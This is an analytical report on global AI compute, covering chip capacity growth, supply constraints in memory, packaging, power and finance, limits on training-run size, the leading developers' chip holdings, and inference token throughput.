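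8-bit capacity per dollar grew about 1.6× a year in 2024 and 2025, based on a trend fitted to those years. Combined with spending growth of 1.7× a year, this implies that total capacity grew 2.7× a year, close to the 2.6× found from the capacity records. Capacity per dollar grew faster than its long-run rate of 30 percent a year because nearly the whole switch to Blackwell happened in those two years.

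Almost all of the improvement in average performance per dollar came from companies switching to newer chips. Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips, so its figure for the GB200 barely changed, from 1.72 times the H100's 2025 level in late 2024 to 1.76 times a year later. Over the same period, H100s and H200s fell from 51 percent of spending to 1 percent, while Blackwell systems rose from 20 percent to 79 percent.

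Chips with small shares of spending also affect average performance per dollar. H20s accounted for about a tenth of spending in the third quarter of 2024 and lowered the average by roughly 8 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 5 percent of spending but provided about 13 percent of the 8-bit capacity. Part of their advantage comes from the dataset pricing them at what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. If more companies buy TPUs at market prices, that advantage will shrink.

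Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, 8-bit capacity per dollar hardly changed, so most of the gain from Blackwell had already happened. The next gain depends on Rubin and the newest TPUs. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports that the TPU 8i delivers 80 percent more performance per dollar than the previous generation. This figure is Google's claim about its own product, and it includes improvements in how chips communicate, which H100e doesn't measure.

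Pilz and colleagues studied individual supercomputers over a longer period and found that spending contributed more. From 2019 to early 2025, the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance therefore grew 2.5× a year, with 2× coming from spending and about 1.26× from performance per dollar. That improvement in performance per dollar is much closer to the long-run trend for chips.

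### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than processor dies, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, according to a March 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The four main designers used about 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory and 87 percent of the advanced packaging.

Packaging capacity is still growing, but more slowly. Epoch AI collected analysts' estimates for the end of each year:

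| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

If TSMC's packaging capacity rises steadily during 2026, it can package about 1.02 million wafers, 1.6 times as many as in 2025. In 2025, packaging supply grew about 2.1× and the computing capacity sold grew 2.7×, so computing capacity per packaged wafer grew about 1.3×. The same improvement in 2026 would allow total computing capacity sold to grow about 2.1×. Using all the packaging left over from 2025 would raise that to 2.4×, but the industry can do this only once. Packaging supply can therefore just about support the recent growth rate. Much faster growth would require far more computing capacity per wafer or packaging from other suppliers.

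The market for high-bandwidth memory has followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2024, from $2.5 billion in the first quarter to $7.5 billion in the fourth. Over the next year it grew by only about half, to $11.2 billion. These figures are in dollars, so they overstate growth in the amount of memory when prices rise.

New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that, according to the investment bank Jefferies, the three companies that dominate the memory market have "unprecedented pricing power". When memory prices rise, a dollar buys less computing capacity. A B300's 288 gigabytes of memory cost about $4,300 at $15 per gigabyte. If that price doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, a $43,200 chip would become 10 percent more expensive. If Nvidia kept its usual 75 percent margin on the extra cost,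 the chip's price would rise 40 percent, which would more than cancel a typical year's improvement in cost-effectiveness.

Designers can respond by using less memory. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering versions of its planned Rubin Ultra chip with less high-bandwidth memory. H100e totals could then keep rising while memory per unit of computing fell, which would hurt work that needs a lot of memory. The same forecast lists memory and the glass fabric, substrates and complex circuit boards beneath the chips as parts that may limit shipments in 2027. It doesn't list TSMC's packaging among the emerging bottlenecks.

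### Power

Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months, according to Epoch AI. These rates equal 2.3× and 3.3× a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4× a year.

If efficiency improved that fast everywhere, increasing running capacity 2.5× a year would require about 1.75× as much power each year. The roughly 33 million H100e that may have been running in September 2026 would need around 40 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Owners would have to add about 30 gigawatts in the next year and more than 50 the year after.

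Companies can take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, but each site also needs a grid connection or its own generators. Amazon's stored racks and the delayed construction projects of 2026 suggest some buyers are already short of powered buildings.

A power shortage would reduce the number of chips installed before it reduced sales, because buyers can store chips for a while and many have already signed contracts for them. Sales could stay strong for several quarters after power had become the real limit. Owners with limited power would also have a reason to pay more for efficient chips, which would partly offset the effect on computing capacity.

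### Money

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that capital spending grew about 70 percent a year while operating cash flow grew about 23 percent. If these trends continued, the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their combined operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending.

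The date ranges from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026 depending on when the cash-flow trend starts, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter. It also differs by company. On these trends, Oracle had already crossed, Amazon was about to, and Microsoft would not cross until the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

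So far investors have supplied the difference. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion in debt and equity by 10 June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. That is about a third of their expected spending for 2026. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. FactSet (2026) also reports large leasing arrangements, which let a company use equipment without paying the full price upfront. Epoch AI's analysis excludes new finance leases from capital spending because they involve little cash when signed, so its trend omits some of the growth in computing capacity.

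AI developers can borrow too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The newsletter concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

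However, the loans depend heavily on larger companies' promises. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the TPU debt and would cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without that support, at 8.5 percent interest compared with 5.75 percent for most of the supported debt. The unsupported lenders charge more partly because they are repaid last. Google provides similar support for the data centres.

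The next deals will also be much harder to finance because of their scale. Broadcom and its financial partners plan more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price, the computing systems alone would cost about $700 billion, twenty times as much as investors have committed so far. Buildings add roughly $11 billion per gigawatt, which brings the total per gigawatt close to the $50 billion that The Information attributes to Huang as the upper end. That article describes capital as the primary bottleneck. Both views can be right if lenders can fund the projects already under way but not several more years of growth at the same rate.

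Spending has also become large compared with the economy. Epoch AI found that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had doubled to 1.4 percent of GDP by the first quarter of 2026. If that investment kept growing 70 percent a year and GDP grew 5 percent, the share would reach about 3.7 percent in two years and 5.9 percent in three.

The next table estimates annual growth in the computing capacity sold under different assumptions.

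| | Capacity per dollar grows 30% a year | Capacity per dollar grows 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 23% a year, like cash flow | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| Spending grows 70% a year | 2.2× | 2.7× |

If buyers could no longer raise outside money, growth would fall towards the rate in the first row. If they can still raise it but new chips bring only the usual improvement, growth would be about 2.2×. Growth of 2.5× requires either another large improvement like Blackwell's or spending that almost doubles every year.

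Revenue growth is the best reason to expect spending to hold up. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion, which makes the company more likely to be able to make its lease payments. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI, much faster than the hyperscalers' capital spending. Demand for tokens also appears to be growing faster than the capacity to supply them.

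### How earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 have turned out too low. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) implies capital spending of about $440 billion in 2025 for the same five companies. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures quoted by The Next Web. These forecasts cover somewhat different kinds of spending, so the rise in the consensus is more informative than the gap between sources.

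Extending the spending trend worked better. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. The same trend gives $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. One accurate quarter is only a limited test of the method, because companies commit to much of their spending months ahead.

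AI chip revenue outpaced one forecast within a year. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) put the market for AI processors and accelerators at $220 billion in 2025, above the $196 billion in Epoch AI's spending data, which covers fewer products. It forecast that the market would pass $500 billion by 2028, which requires growth of about 32 percent a year. At that rate, the market would reach about $290 billion in 2026. Nvidia's compute revenue alone, estimated at $88 billion to $96 billion in the quarter to October 2026, is equivalent to more than $350 billion a year.

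In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, Romeo Dean estimated that the world had about 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025. He predicted that this would grow 2.25× a year to about 100 million by December 2027, with a factor of 1.65 coming from chip production and 1.35 from better chips.

His starting point holds up well, since companies had sold about 9.3 million H100e by the end of March 2025. His growth rate implies about 34 million by the end of September 2026. Estimated sales had reached about 42 million by then, about 25% more. But if chips take three months to install, about 33 million were running, which is very close to his forecast. He was forecasting available capacity, so the installed figure is probably the fairer comparison. The 2026 estimates of sold and installed chips both extend earlier sales trends, so neither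 is a full count.

DIGITIMES predicts shipments of 25.95 million high-end accelerators in 2027, 64.5 percent more than in 2026. For the total capacity sold to grow 2.5×, capacity per chip would have to grow about 1.5×. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship only 18 percent more chips, so Nvidia's average chip would have to become more than twice as powerful for its own capacity to grow that fast. Blackwell improved on Hopper by that much, and Rubin would have to repeat the improvement within a year.

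Google's TPU shipments would grow faster, by 134 percent to 8 million in 2027. That implies about 3.4 million in 2026, which looks high compared with Broadcom's shipments of roughly 485,000 in the second quarter and 800,000 in the third. Broadcom would have to ship about 2.1 million in the other two quarters combined, unless MediaTek supplied a large share. If the 2026 figure is too high, reaching 8 million would take even faster growth than forecast.

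If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the cumulative total will pass 100 million H100e in the third quarter of 2027 and reach about 136 million by the end of that year. If sales instead stay at about 9 million H100e a quarter, the estimate for the third quarter of 2026, the total will still reach about 87 million by the end of 2027.

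## What does the growth mean for training large models?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year since 2020, roughly twice as fast as the world's supply of AI chips. Developers have made up the difference mainly by training for longer and by using a larger share of that supply. Both have limits, so training compute will eventually have to grow more slowly unless chip production speeds up.

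### Why training runs have outgrown the chip supply

A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights. Researchers measure its size in total operations, which is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the size of training runs at 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×), a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, the largest runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

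The closest match for the chip supply over the same period is Nvidia's total computing power, which grew about 2.3× a year from 2019. Longer training explains part of the gap, since Epoch AI found that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. That leaves

5 ÷ (2.3 × 1.4) ≈ 1.55

so each year the largest runs have also used a share of the world's chips about 1.5 times as large, or got more work out of each chip. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does the latter, but it can only double the speed once.

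Training time can't keep rising for long, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a short run started later can overtake a very long one. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of one year and gives a date around 2029, with an interval of 2026 to 2036. Once training time stops rising, the compute used per run would grow about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4) if hardware kept growing at the same rate.

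Evidence on recent training runs is limited because the leading companies rarely publish how much computing they used. Epoch AI had limited data on closed models released after early 2025. The largest known run in its 2026 summary of findings is still that of Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and released in July 2025. Larger runs have probably happened since.

### How large could a run be?

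The world's running chips set an upper bound on the size of a training run:

operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × utilisation × seconds

Assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. In 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed (40 percent utilisation), they could have done at most about 10²⁹ operations, 200 times as many as training Grok 4 took. With 16-bit numbers, the maximum would be half as high.

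By the end of September 2026, about 33 million H100e were running, which raises the bound to 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But if the largest training run has grown 5× a year since Grok 4, it would now use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the bound would be about 60 times larger than that.

In July 2025, the world's running AI chips could have done about 115 times as many operations in 90 days as training Grok 4 took. If training runs grow 5× a year and the chip stock grows 2.5×, that ratio halves every year. A single run would then need every AI chip in the world for 90 days by mid-2032. A developer with a tenth of the world's chips would have to put all of them into one 90-day run by about the start of 2029.

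No developer could come close to using the whole stock, so the table applies the same 90 days and 40 percent utilisation to smaller groups of chips at the end of 2025.

| Chips used | H100e | Operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All running chips | 16 million | 10²⁹ | 200 |
| All of Google's running chips | 3.4 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 42 |
| All chips OpenAI used | 1.74 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 21 |
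| Half of OpenAI's chips | 0.87 million | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 |
| Largest single data centre | 0.47 million | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 6 |

Most of the world's AI chips are unavailable to any one developer because other companies own them. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, and about half of its capacity serves Google Cloud, whose customers include rival developers. The five largest hyperscalers held about 71 percent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Much of the capacity they rent out is already committed under multi-year contracts.

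Developers also need chips to serve users and do research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to run models for users and about half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a final run had used a third of OpenAI's research chips for 90 days at the end of 2025, it would have used about 3.6 times as much computing as Grok 4's training.

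Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainiums are also hard to combine in one training run because they need different software. Developers stop using a chip model for their largest runs a median of 3.9 years after its release, according to Epoch AI, though it is still useful for other work. The H100, which made up roughly 15 percent of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, passed that age in 2026.

### The largest single data centre

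Training is easiest when all the chips are at one site, because they have to exchange results constantly. The table lists some of the sites that have held the record for computing capacity. That record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

| Date | Data centre | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
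| June 2025 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI fitted the trend to only ten records, through May 2026, and both the sizes and the dates are estimates. When it randomly varied them within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, with a central estimate of 3.3×. The record may therefore have grown no faster than the world's chip stock. The largest site had about 3 percent of the world's running capacity in September 2024 and again at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 now has about 4 percent.

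Running all of Colossus 2 for 90 days would give about 9 × 10²⁷ operations, 18 times as many as were used to train Grok 4. If the largest training run keeps growing 5× a year, it will reach that size around spring 2027. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year, so to keep up that growth in the meantime, a developer would have to train for longer or use several sites. Google has already used several sites to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

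The constraint should ease if the next sites open on time. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. A run on the 5× trend would then need about 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations, which Hyperion could do in about 110 days. But Meta would have to use the whole site for that run, so the share of a developer's chips available for one run is probably a tighter limit than the size of its largest site.

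### How much do the leading developers use?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore counts the chips each developer has available, whoever owns them.

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling shortly before, to allow time for installation. An H100's share of a server draws 1,275 watts, and other computing equipment adds about 14 percent, for a total of about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt can power about 690 H100s. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system takes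 about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so one megawatt of Blackwell chips provides about 1,210 H100e.

Epoch AI's model gives OpenAI about 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. That mix averages 945 H100e per megawatt, and

1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model gives 1.74 million H100e, mainly because it also includes some old A100s, which are less efficient. The total depends a good deal on the chip mix, since 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s.

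The result also depends on what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant the power for computing equipment alone. If the figure also covered cooling and other building systems, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e. A separate estimate based on spending supports the higher number. Epoch AI used OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and typical rental prices to estimate 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

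The September 2026 estimates for all five developers are below, in millions of H100e. The last column assumes that 16 million were running worldwide.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Share of running chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
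| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.1 | – | 38% |

These figures changed little from Epoch AI's first estimates in May, which were 1.7 million for OpenAI, at least 1 million for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. Epoch AI only guessed then that Google's and Meta's labs each used about half of their parent company's chips.

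The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are still the weakest. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5.0 million H100e, of which 3.4 million were running. It then assigns DeepMind 35 percent of the half that served Google Cloud, mostly for business use of its Gemini models, and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork. Meta's laboratory shares the company's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assigns the laboratory 52 percent of Meta's running chips, with a range of 33 to 81 percent, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

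The estimate for Anthropic relies on a claim by its rival OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because the company disclosed the number of chips at its two Colossus sites, which provide most of its capacity.

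Despite these uncertainties, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, models with freely downloadable weights, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

Anthropic has grown especially fast since then. Its spending on computing rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* and earlier press reports. If its capacity rose in proportion, Anthropic had about 4 million H100e by the third quarter, but rental prices rose roughly 30 percent during the year, so it may have had only about 3 million. That is 9 to 12 percent of the world's running chips, up from 7 percent at the end of 2025.

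### When the headroom runs out

A developer can grow faster than the world's chip stock only while it takes a larger share of that stock. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing this, and that they will have to slow to the world's growth rate when little is left to take. A developer's share after t years is

share = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world growth)^t

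In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×. Their share rises by a third each year, so it doubles in about 2.4 years and passes 80 percent in just under five.

The illustration depends heavily on how much faster the two companies' capacity grows than the world's running stock. By the power-based estimates, their combined capacity grew about 4.9× in 2025 while the world's stock grew about 3.3×, so it grew about 50 percent faster. With the spending-based estimates for OpenAI, it grew only about 20 percent faster. The table shows what each rate would mean from a starting share of 20 percent.

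| Developers grow faster than the world by | Share doubles in | Share reaches 80% in |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 33% | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

The two companies would reach 80 percent between 2029 and 2033, counting from the end of 2025. Their growth would probably slow before then, because the last chips would be the hardest to get. Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips that run their advertising businesses.

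Some of the chips a developer could add already belong to other developers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $15 billion a year. Most of the share Anthropic gained came from SpaceXAI, so the deal did little to raise the five leading developers' combined share. If all five grew a third faster than the world, their combined share would rise from 38 percent to 80 percent in about 2.6 years.

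A developer could also make its training runs grow faster than its total capacity by moving chips to training from other work. OpenAI has done the opposite, giving research and development a smaller share of its capacity in 2025 than in 2024. Reversing that shift will be costly as long as revenue depends on serving more users.

Faster investment could postpone the slowdown by making the world's total computing capacity grow faster. If the leading developers already had most of the chips and wanted to keep growing 4× a year, total capacity would have to grow 4× a year too. Spending would then have to grow about 3.1× a year (4 ÷ 1.3) with the usual 30 percent yearly gain in cost-effectiveness, or 2.5× with the 60 percent gain of 2024 and 2025. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach roughly $6 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1 percent of the world's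 annual economic output, and thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

A smaller increase is plausible if, as Epoch AI found, financing is not yet the main obstacle. But memory and packaging are scarce, so extra money might raise prices before it raises output. If the growth of training runs slowed to that of global AI chip compute, they would still grow about 2.5× a year.

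Better training methods could make up for some of the lost growth. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective compute would then grow 15× a year if the computing used in training runs grew 5×, and 7.5× a year if it grew 2.5×. A thousandfold gain would take 2.6 years at the faster rate and 3.4 years at the slower one. Without better methods, it would take 4.3 years and 7.5 years.

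That calculation assumes methods improve at the same speed whatever happens to the chip supply. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If slower growth in chips meant fewer or smaller experiments, methods would improve more slowly, and the delay would be longer than 0.8 years.

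## How many tokens could the world's AI chips serve?

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open-weight model. The range is wide because long prompts take far more chip time than short ones. Epoch AI also found signs that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to serve them grew 3.4×.

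### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Serving a request has two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once and save the results in the key-value cache. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and for each new token they read the weights and the user's whole cache again.

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode. Schreiber, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, says that prefill determines how long users wait for the first token and decode determines how fast the rest appear.

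Chips can do arithmetic on some data while they load more. Epoch AI therefore counts only the slower of the two activities:

time = max(arithmetic time, data-movement time)

This rule leaves out the time chips spend sending results to each other. Prime Intellect, an AI company, includes it as a third term. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), an earlier Epoch AI paper, models both network speed and delays. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) also accounts for memory capacity. Epoch AI's 2026 calculation initially ignores communication between chips, then corrects for it using benchmark results.

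### Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack

Epoch AI's example is a GB200 NVL72 rack running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The rack's 72 chips can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and have 13.4 terabytes of memory, which they can read at 576 terabytes a second. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but it uses only 32 billion of them for each token. In the example, each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

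Each active weight requires two operations per token, so a prompt takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ operations (8,000 tokens × 64 billion operations per token), which the rack performs in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, raises this to about 1 millisecond per user. Loading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds (500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s), but the rack needs to load them only once for each batch, the group of requests it handles together.

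Decode loads the weights again for every token of the answer, which takes 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens, however many users share the batch. Each user's cache is about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds half a millisecond per user. The table gives the times in milliseconds for a batch of B users.

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
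| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 × B to 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

With 100 users, prefill takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of data movement. Decode takes at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of data movement.

Each stage leaves part of the chip idle, so operators overlap them. While the memory is busy with one batch's answers, the arithmetic units start on the next batch's prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. Using the higher figure for decode arithmetic, the time per batch becomes

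time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The two terms are equal at about 870 users. With 100 users, the rack generates 109,000 tokens a second, because it spends most of its time reading weights and each read serves few users. With 870 users, it generates 667,000 tokens a second (1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds). Beyond that, batch time grows in proportion to the number of users, so each user's answer arrives more slowly and the total rate stays the same.

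Epoch AI gives two lower figures for this maximum, 610,000 and 640,000 tokens a second. Its full model is more detailed than the formula above and allows for the imperfect overlap between attention and other work. Epoch AI also calculates decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user but uses 0.5 when it adds up the total, an inconsistency that has a larger effect. With 0.3, the maximum would be about 770,000 tokens a second, at roughly 1,100 users.

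Most providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. This triples decode speed for a given batch size but doesn't speed up prefill, so total throughput rises only 1.6 to 2 times. A rack already at its arithmetic limit gains nothing. Speculative decoding mainly helps by letting a rack reach that limit with fewer users, about 220 instead of 870 if each pass produces three tokens and the extra checking takes no extra time.

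Longer prompts also lower the number of users at which batching stops helping, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI estimates that number at 130 for prompts of 25,000 tokens.

### What real systems achieve

At 870 users, the formula gives each user about 770 tokens a second. Epoch AI found that commercial services for large models delivered about 30 to 60 tokens a second per user. Some of the difference arises because operators can choose larger batches to cut costs, but the formula also assumes perfect hardware and software.

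To correct for this, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes it as independent of chip vendors and reproducible. Epoch AI took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, on various Nvidia systems. It then adjusted three numbers until its model best matched the measured wait for the first token and time per token:

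- Arithmetic runs at 65 percent of its rated speed.
- Memory runs at 30 percent of its rated bandwidth.
- Every decoding step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds.

The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend communicating. Without speculative decoding, a single user would get about 130 tokens a second under these corrections, compared with 1,150 under the original formula.

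They lower Epoch AI's estimate for a full rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI requires at least 35 tokens a second for each user, so a 1,000-token answer can take up to 28.6 seconds. If each pass produces three tokens, fixed delays take 1.7 seconds, which leaves 26.9 seconds for arithmetic. Each user's answer needs 2.3 milliseconds of arithmetic (1.5 ÷ 0.65), so the rack can serve about 11,700 users at once, or 408,000 tokens a second in total.

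This calculation doesn't use the 30 percent bandwidth figure, because arithmetic still limits speed at such a large batch size. The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that arithmetic runs at 65 percent of its rated speed. At 50 percent, the result would fall to about 314,000.

The benchmark runs with the highest throughput used systems much smaller than a full 72-chip rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Before the correction, Epoch AI's model overestimated the runs' speed by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller at high throughput, which supports using a smaller correction for a full rack but doesn't show that the chosen correction is the right size.

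Software can also change the result within months. AMD's MI355X chip ran the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens a second in February 2026, according to Wing VC, and at 3,660 in May. This 19-fold improvement came entirely from three changes to an open-source program. The chip's software had been unusually poor, so the average gain across the world's chips must be much smaller. Nvidia's software was more mature, but programmers are still improving it, so a correction fitted to runs from early 2026 will become outdated.

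Throughput also depends on how fast each user's answer has to be. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin NVL72 system from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark:

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user | Wait for first token (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
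| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

The same type of system produced 61 times as many tokens in the second test, but most people would find a nine-second wait too long for a chat. Nexithon Technologies recommends instead measuring goodput, which counts only the requests that meet speed targets. Goodput can fall while total throughput is still rising, because an overloaded system finishes more requests too late. A world total based on goodput would be lower than one based on maximum throughput, by an amount that depends on the targets.

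### From one rack to a world total

Epoch AI applied the corrected model to 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, which contain about 3.4 million chips. It used three prompt lengths, each with a 1,000-token answer. The table also gives capacity with prompt tokens included, since many measures of demand count both prompt and answer tokens.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
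|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Output capacity falls by a factor of 40 from the shortest prompts to the longest, but total tokens processed fall by a factor of less than three. Most of the drop in output therefore occurs because chips spend more time reading the longer prompts.

In early 2026 the average request from a coding agent had a prompt of about 25,000 tokens, according to data that Epoch AI cites. Requests have since grown longer. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens sent through its platform, which passes requests to many companies' models. In October the average agentic request there had 86,200 tokens, about 99 percent of them input and some 900 in the answer. That length is closer to Epoch AI's longest case than to its middle one.

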